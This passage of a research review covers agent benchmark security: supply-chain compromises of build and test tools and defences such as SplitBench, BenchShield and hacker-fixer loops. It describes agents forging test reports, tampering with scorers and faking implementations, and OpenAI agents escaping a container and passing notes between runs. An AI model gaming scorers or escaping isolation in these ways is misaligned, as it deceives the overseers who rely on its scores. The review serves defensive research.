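On long games the results were much better. In ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 on the same budget. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents adapted their harness to each game separately, so these gains are evidence that the adaptation was useful, but not that it produced a harness that is better in general.

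Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the model that writes harness updates from the model that uses them. The choice of writing model made a difference of at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks, but the choice of model using the updates mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a base of 20.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 points from a base of 74.2%.

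These gains are less likely to be due to leakage, because the team scored each task before its log could influence the harness and barred the writers from changing evaluation scripts. However, each figure is the largest gain with any of three writers, which favours lucky results. A gain of 2.6 points may therefore be partly noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a gain of 19.3.

In the broadest and newest comparison, *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four evolution methods with two agent harnesses on two benchmarks, then tested each of the 16 resulting agents eight times on every task. The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 agents, and for 10 on tasks not used in the search. If each agent were equally likely to improve or get worse, 10 or more would improve about 23% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of a general benefit. The two methods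 that focus on engineering the agent's code did better, improving seven of their eight agents on the unseen tasks.

All 16 agents failed some tasks that the original had solved at least once, and solved others that it had not. One agent's average rose by 5.2 points although it no longer solved ten such tasks, so a regression check on the average would have passed it. Some of this change is chance, because an agent that solves a task one time in eight will fail all eight attempts about 34% of the time. Tasks that the original solved nearly every time would make a more reliable regression set. Cost needs a separate check, since 8 of the 11 agents with higher averages cost more per attempt.

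## Attacks on software build and test systems

An agent that edits its own scorer already has access to the harness, but outsiders can also get in through the libraries it loads, the tools that report test results, the steps that CI runs and the servers that build each release. Attackers have compromised all four since 2019, and investigators have published detailed accounts.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor among the test files

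XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools whose library, liblzma, runs inside many other Linux programs. Linux distributions trusted the project's maintainers and the release archives they published. On March 29, 2024, Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had hidden a backdoor, a secret way into a computer, in both the project's repository and its release archives.

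Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like sample data for the project's tests, though no test in version 5.6.0 used them. A smaller part, which activated the hidden code when someone built the library, was only in the release archives. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that a person who looked at the repository would have seen nothing wrong. The backdoor interfered with ssh, the standard program for logging in to a server remotely, and probably let the attacker in without permission.

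The first affected version came out in late February and the second on March 9, so the backdoor was in public releases for about a month. Few distributions had adopted either version, and most of those were still testing it.

Freund, who is not a security researcher, had noticed ssh logins using a lot of processor time and a memory-checking tool reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The slowdown did not appear at first when Freund started the login service by hand, because the hidden code checked its environment and often stayed inactive when someone was investigating. The hidden code had also caused crashes on some systems, and the second version contained "fixes" for them that the same contributor had discussed on public mailing lists. Freund therefore thought it more likely that the contributor was involved than that someone had broken into the contributor's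 computer. Freund urged users to upgrade at once, and another developer wrote a script to detect affected systems.

Reviewers tend to read code closely but accept test data with little scrutiny. In an evaluation harness, that data can include images, archives and long recorded outputs that nobody can usefully read line by line. Content hashes would not have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the malicious files were the official ones. Simple checks for test files that no test uses, and for differences between the release archive and the repository, might have raised suspicion. A speed test could also have caught the backdoor, since logins took 2.7 times as long, but it would have had to time the login service under normal conditions, not just the compression library.

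### Codecov: an altered reporting tool

Codecov's coverage checks depend on a program that runs in each customer's CI and sends Codecov the coverage report. In 2021 this program was the Bash Uploader, a script that customers could download and run in a single step. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker found a storage key in one of the company's public Docker images and used it to change the script. The altered version also sent the attacker the repository's address and the CI run's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. Codecov's add-ons for three CI services relied on the same script, so they were affected too.

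The changes began on January 31, 2021, according to *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They lasted until April 1, when a customer found that the script's hash differed from the one Codecov had published on GitHub. Codecov restored the script and, two weeks later, told its customers. It also revoked the stolen key, replaced all its other production keys, set up an alarm for any change to the script, and began replacing the script with a signed program.

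The hash exposed the attack because it was stored separately from the script, and the attacker had changed only the script. Customers could have made the same comparison throughout those two months, but Codecov admits that it had not properly documented how. A harness can compare the hashes automatically before each run and block the run if they differ, so that detection doesn't depend on a careful customer.

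The uploader needed little more than a coverage report, yet it could read every secret in the CI run. Test tools often have more access than the code they test, because teams add them to a job that already holds credentials for other steps. A scorer needs only the candidate's outputs and the reference answers, but it may run in a job that also holds keys for the model provider, the baseline store and the release system. Langfuse limited this risk by giving its scorers credentials with almost no permissions.

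The altered script was also the program that delivered the coverage figures, so the attacker could have falsified them. Codecov's account describes only theft.

### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, software for managing computer networks. Customers trusted its signed releases, which the company built from source code on a server it trusted. *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate the attack, describes malware on that server. Whenever a build of Orion began, the malware replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished. The attackers also took care to avoid build errors, which would have led developers to investigate.

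SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* gives most of the dates:

- September 2019: the earliest suspicious activity that investigators had found at that time
- October 2019: an Orion release with changes that apparently tested whether the attackers could insert code
- February 20, 2020: the start of builds with the backdoor
- June 2020: the attackers remove their code
- December 12, 2020: SolarWinds learns of the attack from outside.

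SolarWinds later moved its date for the start of the attack back to January 2019, when the attackers were already exploring its network, the security news site Duo reported. The victims included the security company FireEye, whose network the attackers entered through Orion (Krebs on Security, 2020).

Two customers had previously contacted SolarWinds about problems that may have been related. The company investigated the first case with the customer and two security firms, and none of them found the backdoor.

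Sudhakar Ramakrishna, SolarWinds' chief executive, told the US Senate that three versions of Orion were affected (*Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, 2021). He said that the company had repaired them within three days of learning of the attack and was re-signing its products with new certificates. It was also adding checks that each release matched its source code, and planned to build the same source on several independent systems. He said that code signing alone had proved inadequate. A valid signature did not show that the build was clean, which was also true of Ultralytics' attestations.

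Developers who reviewed the source before or after the build would have seen the correct file. Similarly, a harness that hashes its scorer before and after a run could get two matching hashes even if a different scorer ran in between. As with the Diffusers flaws, the check has to cover the copy that runs.

Comparing independent builds from two systems would reveal the change unless the attacker altered both systems in the same way. This check requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Only SolarWinds could have used it for Orion, because customers did not have the source. Teams that buy a closed scoring service cannot use it either, for the same reason.

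### tj-actions: version tags that moved

A GitHub Action is a ready-made step that a project can add to its CI. One called `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a proposed change affects, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. Many of them specified the version by a tag, such as v39, which anyone with write access to the action's repository can point at different code.

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, 2025) traces how the attacker got that access. The attacker first compromised an action from another project, reviewdog, which may have been easy to enter because it automatically gave past contributors write permission. One of the tj-actions project's CI jobs used the reviewdog action indirectly, and running the job exposed a token with write access. The attacker then moved every version tag of `changed-files` to one malicious commit. Its code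 printed the CI run's secrets in the run's log, which anyone can read if the project is public.

The cryptocurrency company Coinbase seems to have been the first target. The attacker obtained a token with write access to one of its repositories less than two hours before the wider attack, but did not manage to use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages.

The wider attack began at about 16:00 UTC on March 14, 2025, according to Sharma's *Harden-Runner detection* (2025). Sharma's company, StepSecurity, discovered it when its monitoring tool detected a CI run contacting an unexpected internet address. GitHub removed the action 22 hours after the attack began and restored a clean copy eight hours later. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists version 46.0.1 as the fix. Projects also had to replace any secrets that had appeared in a log.

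Staying on an old version gave no protection, because the attacker had moved the old tags too. Projects that specified the full hash of a commit from before the attack would have kept running the original code. Recording the scorer's commit hash with evaluation results would similarly show that its code had changed, even if the version was still listed as "v39". GitHub's audit log might not have shown the attack, since it did not record tag changes for organisations on the free plan.

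An action like this can also affect a test result without changing a scorer. Projects can use the list of changed files to decide which tests to run, and GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if it is skipped.

### Trivy: normal results from a compromised scanner

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in CI, where it gives a verdict on each new version, much as a scorer does. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that attackers exploited a configuration mistake in late February 2026 and stole a privileged token. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced credentials, but missed some.

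On March 19 the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also moved version tags in two GitHub Actions that run Trivy. They moved 76 of 77 tags in one (75 according to another passage in the same account) and all seven in the other. They copied the original authors' names and dates onto the new commits, so the history looked normal at a glance.

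The malicious code in the actions stole credentials before the real scan began. The scan then ran as usual, and users saw the output they expected. Running Trivy on a sample with known vulnerabilities, the equivalent of a known-answer test, would therefore not have revealed the malicious code.

Aqua's team noticed the attack and contained it after about three hours, although one of the actions remained unsafe for about twelve hours. But the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions on March 22. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded Trivy from Docker Hub under certain tags, including "latest", between March 19 and March 23 might have had credentials stolen.

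Aqua deleted the malicious files, restored the tags and revoked the credentials of its automated accounts. It is adding attestations to future releases. Its commercial product was not affected because the company builds it on separate systems and adopts code from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua suspects the attackers changed the tags before locking them. Locking a baseline would likewise preserve any error already in it.

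### LiteLLM: from the scanner to an AI library

The Trivy attack spread to software closer to AI evaluation. LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to many companies' AI models. Its developers ran Trivy in CI to look for security problems. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe the attackers obtained credentials through Trivy and used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on March 24, 2026. This bypassed the project's normal release process and left its source code untouched. These versions searched for passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

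PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) cites a count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Some of these were probably automated or repeated, so the number of people affected may be much lower. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions.

The attack was discovered quickly because a mistake in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

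LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, compared months of earlier releases with the source code, and found no other altered versions. On March 30 they published a clean version through a new release system with isolated environments.

Comet, which makes AI evaluation software, checked its own repositories after the attack. Its *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that repositories with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, were fully protected, while those that installed the newest version were vulnerable. LiteLLM's official Docker image was also safe because it used fixed versions.

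### Later incidents in 2026

In early May 2026, Braintrust, a platform for evaluating AI systems, learned that intruders had entered one of its cloud accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the account held customers' keys for AI providers and that Braintrust told customers to replace them. A platform that runs models on its customers' behalf needs such keys, which makes it attractive even to thieves who have no interest in the evaluation scores.

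LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces it to a configuration file that the company accidentally published in May. The company removed the file but did not revoke the key inside it. An attacker used that key to take control of all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. Trivy's attackers had also relied on credentials that remained valid after a known leak, and the second round of the Ultralytics attack used an old token that nobody had revoked.

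The malicious LiteLLM version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for about two hours on October 21 and had about 49,000 downloads. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attackers also distributed it through Docker Hub. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that it stole credentials and could load further code from the internet. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

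This time the package came through the project's official release system. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) summarises the developers' report that the attacker pointed that system at a lookalike repository, and the system built, signed and published the result. A user who checked only for a valid signature would have had no warning. The malware also ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, so it could have run alongside a scorer that never imported LiteLLM and whose own code was unchanged.

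### Which precautions would have helped

Nobody tested these precautions against the attacks, but the published accounts make it fairly clear which would have worked. The table assumes that a team had pinned a version from before the attack:

| Incident | Time before discovery or removal | Pin the exact code by hash | Wait a week before upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | About a month | Only until the next upgrade | No |
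| Codecov | Two months | Yes | No |
| SolarWinds | About nine months | Only until the next upgrade | No |
| tj-actions | 22 hours | Yes | No |
| Trivy's GitHub Actions | 4 to 12 hours | Yes | No |
| Trivy scanner | 3 hours on GitHub, 3 days on Docker Hub | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | 40 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | 2 hours | Yes | Yes |

Waiting before installing a new release helps if other people quickly discover that it is malicious. It does nothing when an attacker changes code that a team already uses, as happened with Codecov, tj-actions and Trivy's actions, and it delays security fixes. Pinning protects against such changes, but a team that upgraded to a bad version of XZ or Orion would have pinned the backdoor.

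Comparing the release with the reviewed source would have been the most useful check for XZ and SolarWinds. This takes more work, and differences are not always suspicious, because a release can contain files that the build process generated. A small team could make this comparison only for its scorer and the few packages that the scorer loads.

### Theft and false scores

Most of these attackers wanted credentials or access to other computers, and none of the accounts reports a falsified test result. A false result could even have exposed the attackers. Trivy's users had less reason to investigate while their scans looked normal, and the SolarWinds attackers took care to keep the builds working.

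The incidents therefore show that outsiders can reach the code and data that a harness relies on, but not how often anyone uses that access to hide a system's worse performance. Such tampering may be much rarer than theft, because any thief can use or sell a cloud password, whereas a false score benefits only someone with an interest in that release.

Slow logins, crashing machines and unexpected network traffic exposed three of these attacks, but an altered scorer may cause no such symptoms. The hash comparison that exposed the Codecov attack would still work, because it detects a change to the code regardless of what the new code does.

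An attacker can also use stolen credentials to produce a false score. The stolen tj-actions and Coinbase tokens gave their holder write access to a repository, and on GitHub anyone with write access can set the status of a check. A team whose CI secrets have leaked therefore needs to replace them and compare its scorer, baselines and recorded alerts with copies that the stolen credentials could not have changed.

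## Separating the running of tests from the judging of results

Codecov's uploader needed to read only one coverage report, but it could read every secret in the CI run. Security engineers reduce this kind of risk with privilege separation, which divides a system into parts and gives each part only the access it needs, so an attacker who takes over one part does not control the rest. Agent benchmarks need this separation because the harness has to run code the agent wrote. If that code shares a container with the tests and the expected answers, it can control the verdict.

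Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, apply privilege separation to benchmarks with a framework called SplitBench. Atinafu and Cohen locked the scorer, which keeps the scoring code intact. SplitBench must also give the right verdict when the candidate's code has taken over the whole test environment.

### One task from start to finish

DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. One of them asks the agent to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter, "ace". In the original benchmark, one test file holds the expression, the expected answer and the comparison, and it runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench handles the task differently:

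1. The agent works in its own environment, where it can try out any expression it likes.
2. After that environment stops, SplitBench captures the files that the agent changed in the project's folder. It ignores test files and compiled leftovers, and it limits the number and size of the files.
3. It copies the captured files into a fresh copy of the original environment, without network access, and builds the modified ABS program there.
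4. A trusted scorer outside this environment, which the paper calls the Oracle, sends in the test expressions without their answers.
5. A small program called an adapter runs each expression and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the declared format and size.
7. The Oracle compares every value with the expected one.

The full task has 109 test inputs, and the candidate passes only if all its values are right.

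The candidate's code can take over the adapter and send back anything, including a message that every test passed, but the Oracle doesn't accept verdicts from the environment. It compares the returned values with expected answers, such as "ace" for one expression and "fedcba" for another, which never enter the environment. The code has to work out those answers from the inputs, which for a well-tested task means solving it. SWE-bench's harness, by contrast, accepted the container's report of which tests had passed.

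SplitBench also fails closed. A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply counts as a wrong answer. If the container software itself breaks, the attempt gets no verdict.

The only parts of the scoring that have to stay secret are the hidden test data and a random seed. This matters because an agent may have seen a published benchmark's code during training.

### Six kinds of attack and four goals

Houlamy and colleagues sort the known attacks on agent benchmarks into six classes and derive four security goals from them:

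| Attack class | What goes wrong | Goal it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests | Mutual isolation |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they use | Mutual isolation |
| Forged observations | The harness believes a false report of success | Verdict integrity |
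| Malicious evidence | The candidate's output breaks the program that reads it | Verdict integrity |
| Cross-case interference | One test leaves something behind that changes another | Test case isolation |
| Access-policy misuse | The agent reaches sites it doesn't need, or misuses a permitted one | Access control |

Mutual isolation means the agent and the scorer run in separate environments, and the agent's work passes between them through one defined channel. Verdict integrity means only the scorer decides whether an attempt passes. Test case isolation keeps each test from affecting the others, and access control limits the agent to resources the task explicitly allows.

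Interference between test cases is easy to overlook because each test can be correct on its own. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks for a program that works in both Python and C. The original harness ran the Python side and then the C side in the same environment, so the Python side could replace the compiled C program. A submission whose C side printed nothing could therefore pass. SplitBench gives each case a new environment and destroys it afterwards.

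The team found that one of its own Oracles was vulnerable to malicious evidence. The Oracle reserved memory based on a number the candidate reported, so a huge number could have used up the machine's memory. Every Oracle now runs under a memory limit.

Access control is the goal SplitBench meets least fully, because it can restrict which sites an agent reaches but not what the agent does there. In the incident that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used a permitted software mirror to pass notes between runs.

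### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE 1.1. For each task, one Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote the scoring and another looked for ways to break it. They repeated this until the second agent approved.

| | Terminal-Bench | DeepSWE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 89 | 113 | 202 |
| Converted | 68 | 112 | 180 |
| Excluded by SplitBench's design | 14 | 0 | 14 |
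| Excluded for other reasons | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The median cost was about $10 per task at public prices. The total of about $3,000 implies a mean of nearly $17, so some tasks cost far more than the median. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and the repairs made after the team changed its rules. The review added to the cost, but the reviewer asked for changes to 173 of the 180 conversions and found a security problem in 67.

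To check that the converted tasks still measured the same thing, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt them, then scored the same files with both the original scorer and SplitBench. The two scorers agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original scorer wrongly counted crashed tests as passed. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which only the original scorer used. The last involved a program that behaved differently from run to run.

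The 98.7% excludes seven attempts that SplitBench rejected without scoring because two conversions wrongly disallowed a type of file link. If all seven had been disagreements, the figure would be 98.2%. The 98.7% also excludes five tasks that depend on something a copy of the files cannot include, such as a running server.

Pass rates under SplitBench were similar to those under the original scorers, but perhaps not similar enough for a regression check. GPT passed 142 of 179 tasks under the original scorers in both runs, but under SplitBench it passed 140 in one run and 134 in the other. The larger gap, 4.5 percentage points, may be due to chance, since the agent solved every task afresh and Sonnet's score rose by 5 tasks in the same run. SplitBench is also more restrictive and turns off web search, for example. A team that adopts it should rescore the baseline rather than compare a new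 SplitBench score with a score from the original scorer.

### The 429 prepared attacks

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks tailored to the tasks. The original scorers accepted 230 of them, or 54%, and SplitBench accepted none.

The study's design guaranteed SplitBench's zero, because the team included a conversion only if it rejected every attack written for it. The result shows that known attacks can be blocked without losing the task, but it does not estimate how SplitBench would do against new ones. The 230 is more informative because nobody had adjusted the original scorers to reject these attacks.

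### Attackers who could read the scoring code

In a harder test, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each converted task without solving it. It made one attempt per task with only a general description of SplitBench, and another with the task's adapter and the Oracle's code. It never had the hidden test data.

| | General description only | Full knowledge of the scoring code |
|---|---|---|
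| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |

Weak tests let through most of the successful attacks. One task asks the agent to count the tokens, or units of text, in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker passed by submitting a file with every number below ten million. SplitBench keeps the original tests, so it accepted the file too. The original scorers accepted 40 of the 47 submissions that exploited weak tests and rejected the other seven for unrelated reasons.

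The 75% is an average over two very different benchmarks. When the attacker had full knowledge, 28 of the 33 attacks that passed because of weak tests were on Terminal-Bench, where the attacker completed at most 68 attempts. Weak tests alone therefore let through at least 41% of attacks there, compared with five of at least 100 on DeepSWE.

The three faked implementations exploited a different limit. The Oracle can check the values but not how the candidate produced them. One task asked the agent to add new statistics to a software library. The candidate passed the calls to another library that already computes those statistics, so its values were right. In the other two, an attacker who had read the scoring code could predict the expected response, such as an error message, and return it without building the feature. A stricter test would have to check for something that only a real implementation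 can produce.

Both conversion errors were simple. One conversion never scored the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the other, a comment in the Oracle's code stated the expected answer. The reviewing agent had approved both conversions. The team recommends that a person read each conversion if nobody attacks it first.

The attacker found no flaw in SplitBench itself, which is encouraging but limited evidence. It had only one try per task at each level. Its instructions also ruled out escaping the container and attacking the network controls, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the work. The researchers reviewed those parts of the code separately.

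### What SplitBench leaves open

SplitBench assumes that the isolation software works. OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container and take control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on Docker, whose containers share the host's kernel, so such a flaw would defeat all its boundaries at once. The design would also work with small virtual machines, which isolate more strongly.

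SplitBench does not support tasks with a speed target. The candidate controls everything in the environment where it runs, so a running time reported from there is no more trustworthy than a report that the tests passed. The framework also cannot score a running service or a task that needs special system privileges.

Its most important limit for regression checks is that a candidate can often forge the outcomes of tests of existing features. Most DeepSWE tasks run such tests, sometimes thousands of them, to confirm that a change has not broken anything else. Converting them all would have taken a lot of resources, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the forgeable outcomes that the original test program reports. A candidate must still return the right values for the new feature to pass, but it could hide that it broke something else.

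Repairing weak tests is separate work. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the repairs as version 2.1. The defects included tests that checked too little and instructions that demanded too much. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, though the ranking hardly changed. A baseline from before the repairs could therefore be too low, as with CORE-Bench.

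### Separate sandboxes and the Rewardkit Worker

Harbor (2026), whose software runs both of these benchmarks, introduced a simpler form of separation in May. A task can now run its tests in a different sandbox from the agent's, and only files listed in the task pass between the two. The agent's changes to other files or programs do not carry over. Running processes do not carry over either, so this setup does not work for tasks whose tests need them.

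According to Terminal-Bench, version 3.0 of the benchmark uses this arrangement, which prevents many kinds of reward hacking. However, the submitted code may still run beside the tests in the second sandbox, where the tests still produce the verdict. DeepSWE already worked this way, and SplitBench's developers consider it vulnerable to forged reports. The invalid Lean proof that got past a separate scorer also came from Terminal-Bench 3.

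Harbor's *Reward Kit* describes a package for writing scorers, either as Python functions or as instructions for a language-model judge. In October 2026, after an audit of Terminal-Bench's scorers, Harbor's developers proposed a further barrier, the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code under a user account with few permissions. Terminal-Bench began adopting it in November.

Houlamy and colleagues agree with the Worker's premise that submitted code should not report its own result, but identify three differences from SplitBench. The Worker keeps the expected answers in the same container as the submitted code, protected by file permissions. Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust, and a scorer that relies on the submitted program's own exit status can still be fooled. Test cases also share a container and may interfere with each other. The Worker is probably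 easier to add to an existing task, but Houlamy and colleagues knew of no accompanying publication, and there are no public figures for its effect or cost.

### BenchShield's record of each run

SplitBench tries to make a false pass impossible, while BenchShield looks for evidence of one. Before a run, BenchShield searches the task's files for ways to reach the score improperly. During the run, it records events such as a file passing to the scorer or the harness reading the reward, and sends questions of meaning to language-model auditors. It then gives one of four verdicts: no violation found, a weakness the agent did not use, a violation by the agent, or not enough evidence.

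Zheng and colleagues tested these verdicts on 144 runs with known correct classifications. BenchShield was right in 96% of its definite verdicts. It abstained in 18 cases, so it classified 84% of all runs correctly. It cleared none of the 60 deliberate exploits, but it wrongly flagged three of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks. A language model that saw only the agent's transcript was right 36% of the time, which is a strong argument for recording what the harness does as well as what the agent writes.

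The team also estimated how much separation would achieve without monitoring, by reviewing 419 recorded exploits in 178 task packages and judging which ones each isolation measure would have made impossible. Running the scorer in a separate environment would have blocked the exploits in 82–95% of the vulnerable packages for four kinds of failure: visible answers, control over the scorer, undeclared files and rewards read from the wrong place. No isolation measure would have helped when a scorer counted a crash as a pass or when the test was too weak. These are judgements about past exploits, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

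Searching one task's files cost about $2, and a full verdict on one run cost $5–$10. The part that checks recorded events needs no language model and took less than two minutes.

### Repairing scorers by attacking them

Other researchers leave the verdict in the scorer's own environment and try to make the scorer harder to fool. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the scorer to reject the attack, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. BenchJack uses similar rounds of attack and repair.

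The hacker can read the scorer's code, which helps a weak model find attacks that a stronger one might discover later. On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, one such hacker made the reference program do extra work before each timed run, and the reported speedup was 93,862-fold. A stronger model that could not see the code made 49 attempts, and none used this method.

The team ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired scorers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

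| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published methods that succeed | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeed | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result depended on a repair made after the loop had finished. To save money, the team had used a fixed reference solution instead of a solver agent, and this solution did not submit GPU code in the standard way. The fixer blocked the standard way, and the final scorer rejected every honest attempt as well as every attack, a fault that testing only attacks would not have revealed. The researchers noticed and had the fixer relax two defences, which restored the honest pass rate without letting any tested attack through.

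On Terminal-Bench, the repaired scorers rejected more honest work even though a solver agent took part. If a regression check used a baseline from the old scorer, an 11-point fall in honest passes could look like a regression in the candidate.

### Weaker models against stronger attackers

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, combined the loop with separation. Their system first moves the scorer to its own sandbox, then runs up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. It accepts a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, known honest solutions still pass, and a new solver succeeds without help. They call the approach weak-to-strong because GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, prepares the scorers for stronger attackers. The results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks show what each stage contributed:

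| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original | Scorer separated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without hints that succeed | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published methods that succeed | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by an agent that has read the scorer's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation stopped most of the published attacks, which rely on replacing tools in a shared environment. It did almost nothing against an attacker who had read the scorer's code, because that attacker could tailor a submission to the checks. Adding the loop to separation reduced that attacker's successes by a third. The loop without separation left them at 92.8%, so the two defences work much better together.

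Repeating the repair also mattered. When the team collected up to 15 attacks and then made a single repair, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, 83.3% of informed attacks still succeeded. Removing the safeguards lowered the success rate of informed attacks only slightly, from 63.1% to 57.5%, and the pass rate for honest solutions fell to 71.2%.

The loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, excluding some judging and review calls, and about $4.42 per KernelBench task. On KernelBench, the system also timed the submitted code from a separate process, which partly addresses the speed tests that SplitBench excludes. The success rate of attacks without hints fell from 93.1% to 3.1% once the scorer and timer were separate, and to zero after the loop, but 81.1% of attacks by an agent that had read the code still succeeded.

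This 63.1% can't be compared directly with SplitBench's 25% to judge how much more secure SplitBench is, because the attackers were different models and the sets of tasks differed. SplitBench's attacker also never saw the expected answers, whereas a scorer's source code often contains them. On Terminal-Bench alone, SplitBench let through at least 41% of informed attacks.

### Trust, effect and cost compared

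| Approach | What it has to trust | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitBench | The isolation software, the framework and each task's tests | Rejected 75% of informed attacks | About $10 per task, once |
| Rewardkit Worker | The kernel, the task's container image, file permissions and the author's choices | No public figures | No public figures |
| BenchShield | The evaluation host and its monitors, and language-model auditors for questions of meaning | 96% of definite verdicts correct | About $2 per task, and $5–$10 per run |
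| Separation with a hacker-fixer loop | The isolation software and a scorer that still runs beside submitted code | Informed attacks fell from 99.3% to 63.1% | About $1.45 per task, once |

How costs grow with the number of runs may matter more than the individual prices. Converting 180 tasks to SplitBench cost about $3,000, and agents took almost the same time per attempt as before. At $5–$10 each, full BenchShield verdicts on 500 runs would cost $2,500–$5,000, and the next 500 would cost as much again. A team that tests every change would therefore probably convert its tasks once and reserve the full BenchShield audit for the runs that decide a release.

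The methods also cover different failures. SplitBench would accept the customer records that an agent copied from a public repository, because the values are correct. BenchShield recorded that download as a violation. A hacker-fixer loop could strengthen the weak tests that SplitBench inherits, but nobody has yet published a test of that combination.

All these repairs change the scorer, so they also affect the baseline. Terminal-Bench 4.0 introduced a version-numbering rule for this. A change to the agent's environment or the set of tasks raises the first number, and users have to run their agents again. A change to the scorer raises the second number, and users can apply the new scorer to the files they kept from earlier runs.

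## Checking a recorded score afterwards

Users can tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers when they can rescore files from earlier runs. Teams face a similar decision when someone finds a flaw in a harness or another company supplies a score. They need to know whether the stated code produced the score, whether a repeat run would give the same result, and whether the candidate earned the score. Signed records help answer the first question, repeated runs the second, and a review of the agent's actions the third.

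### A signed record for one score

A content hash identifies a file, but it takes a digital signature to show who vouches for it. The signer signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

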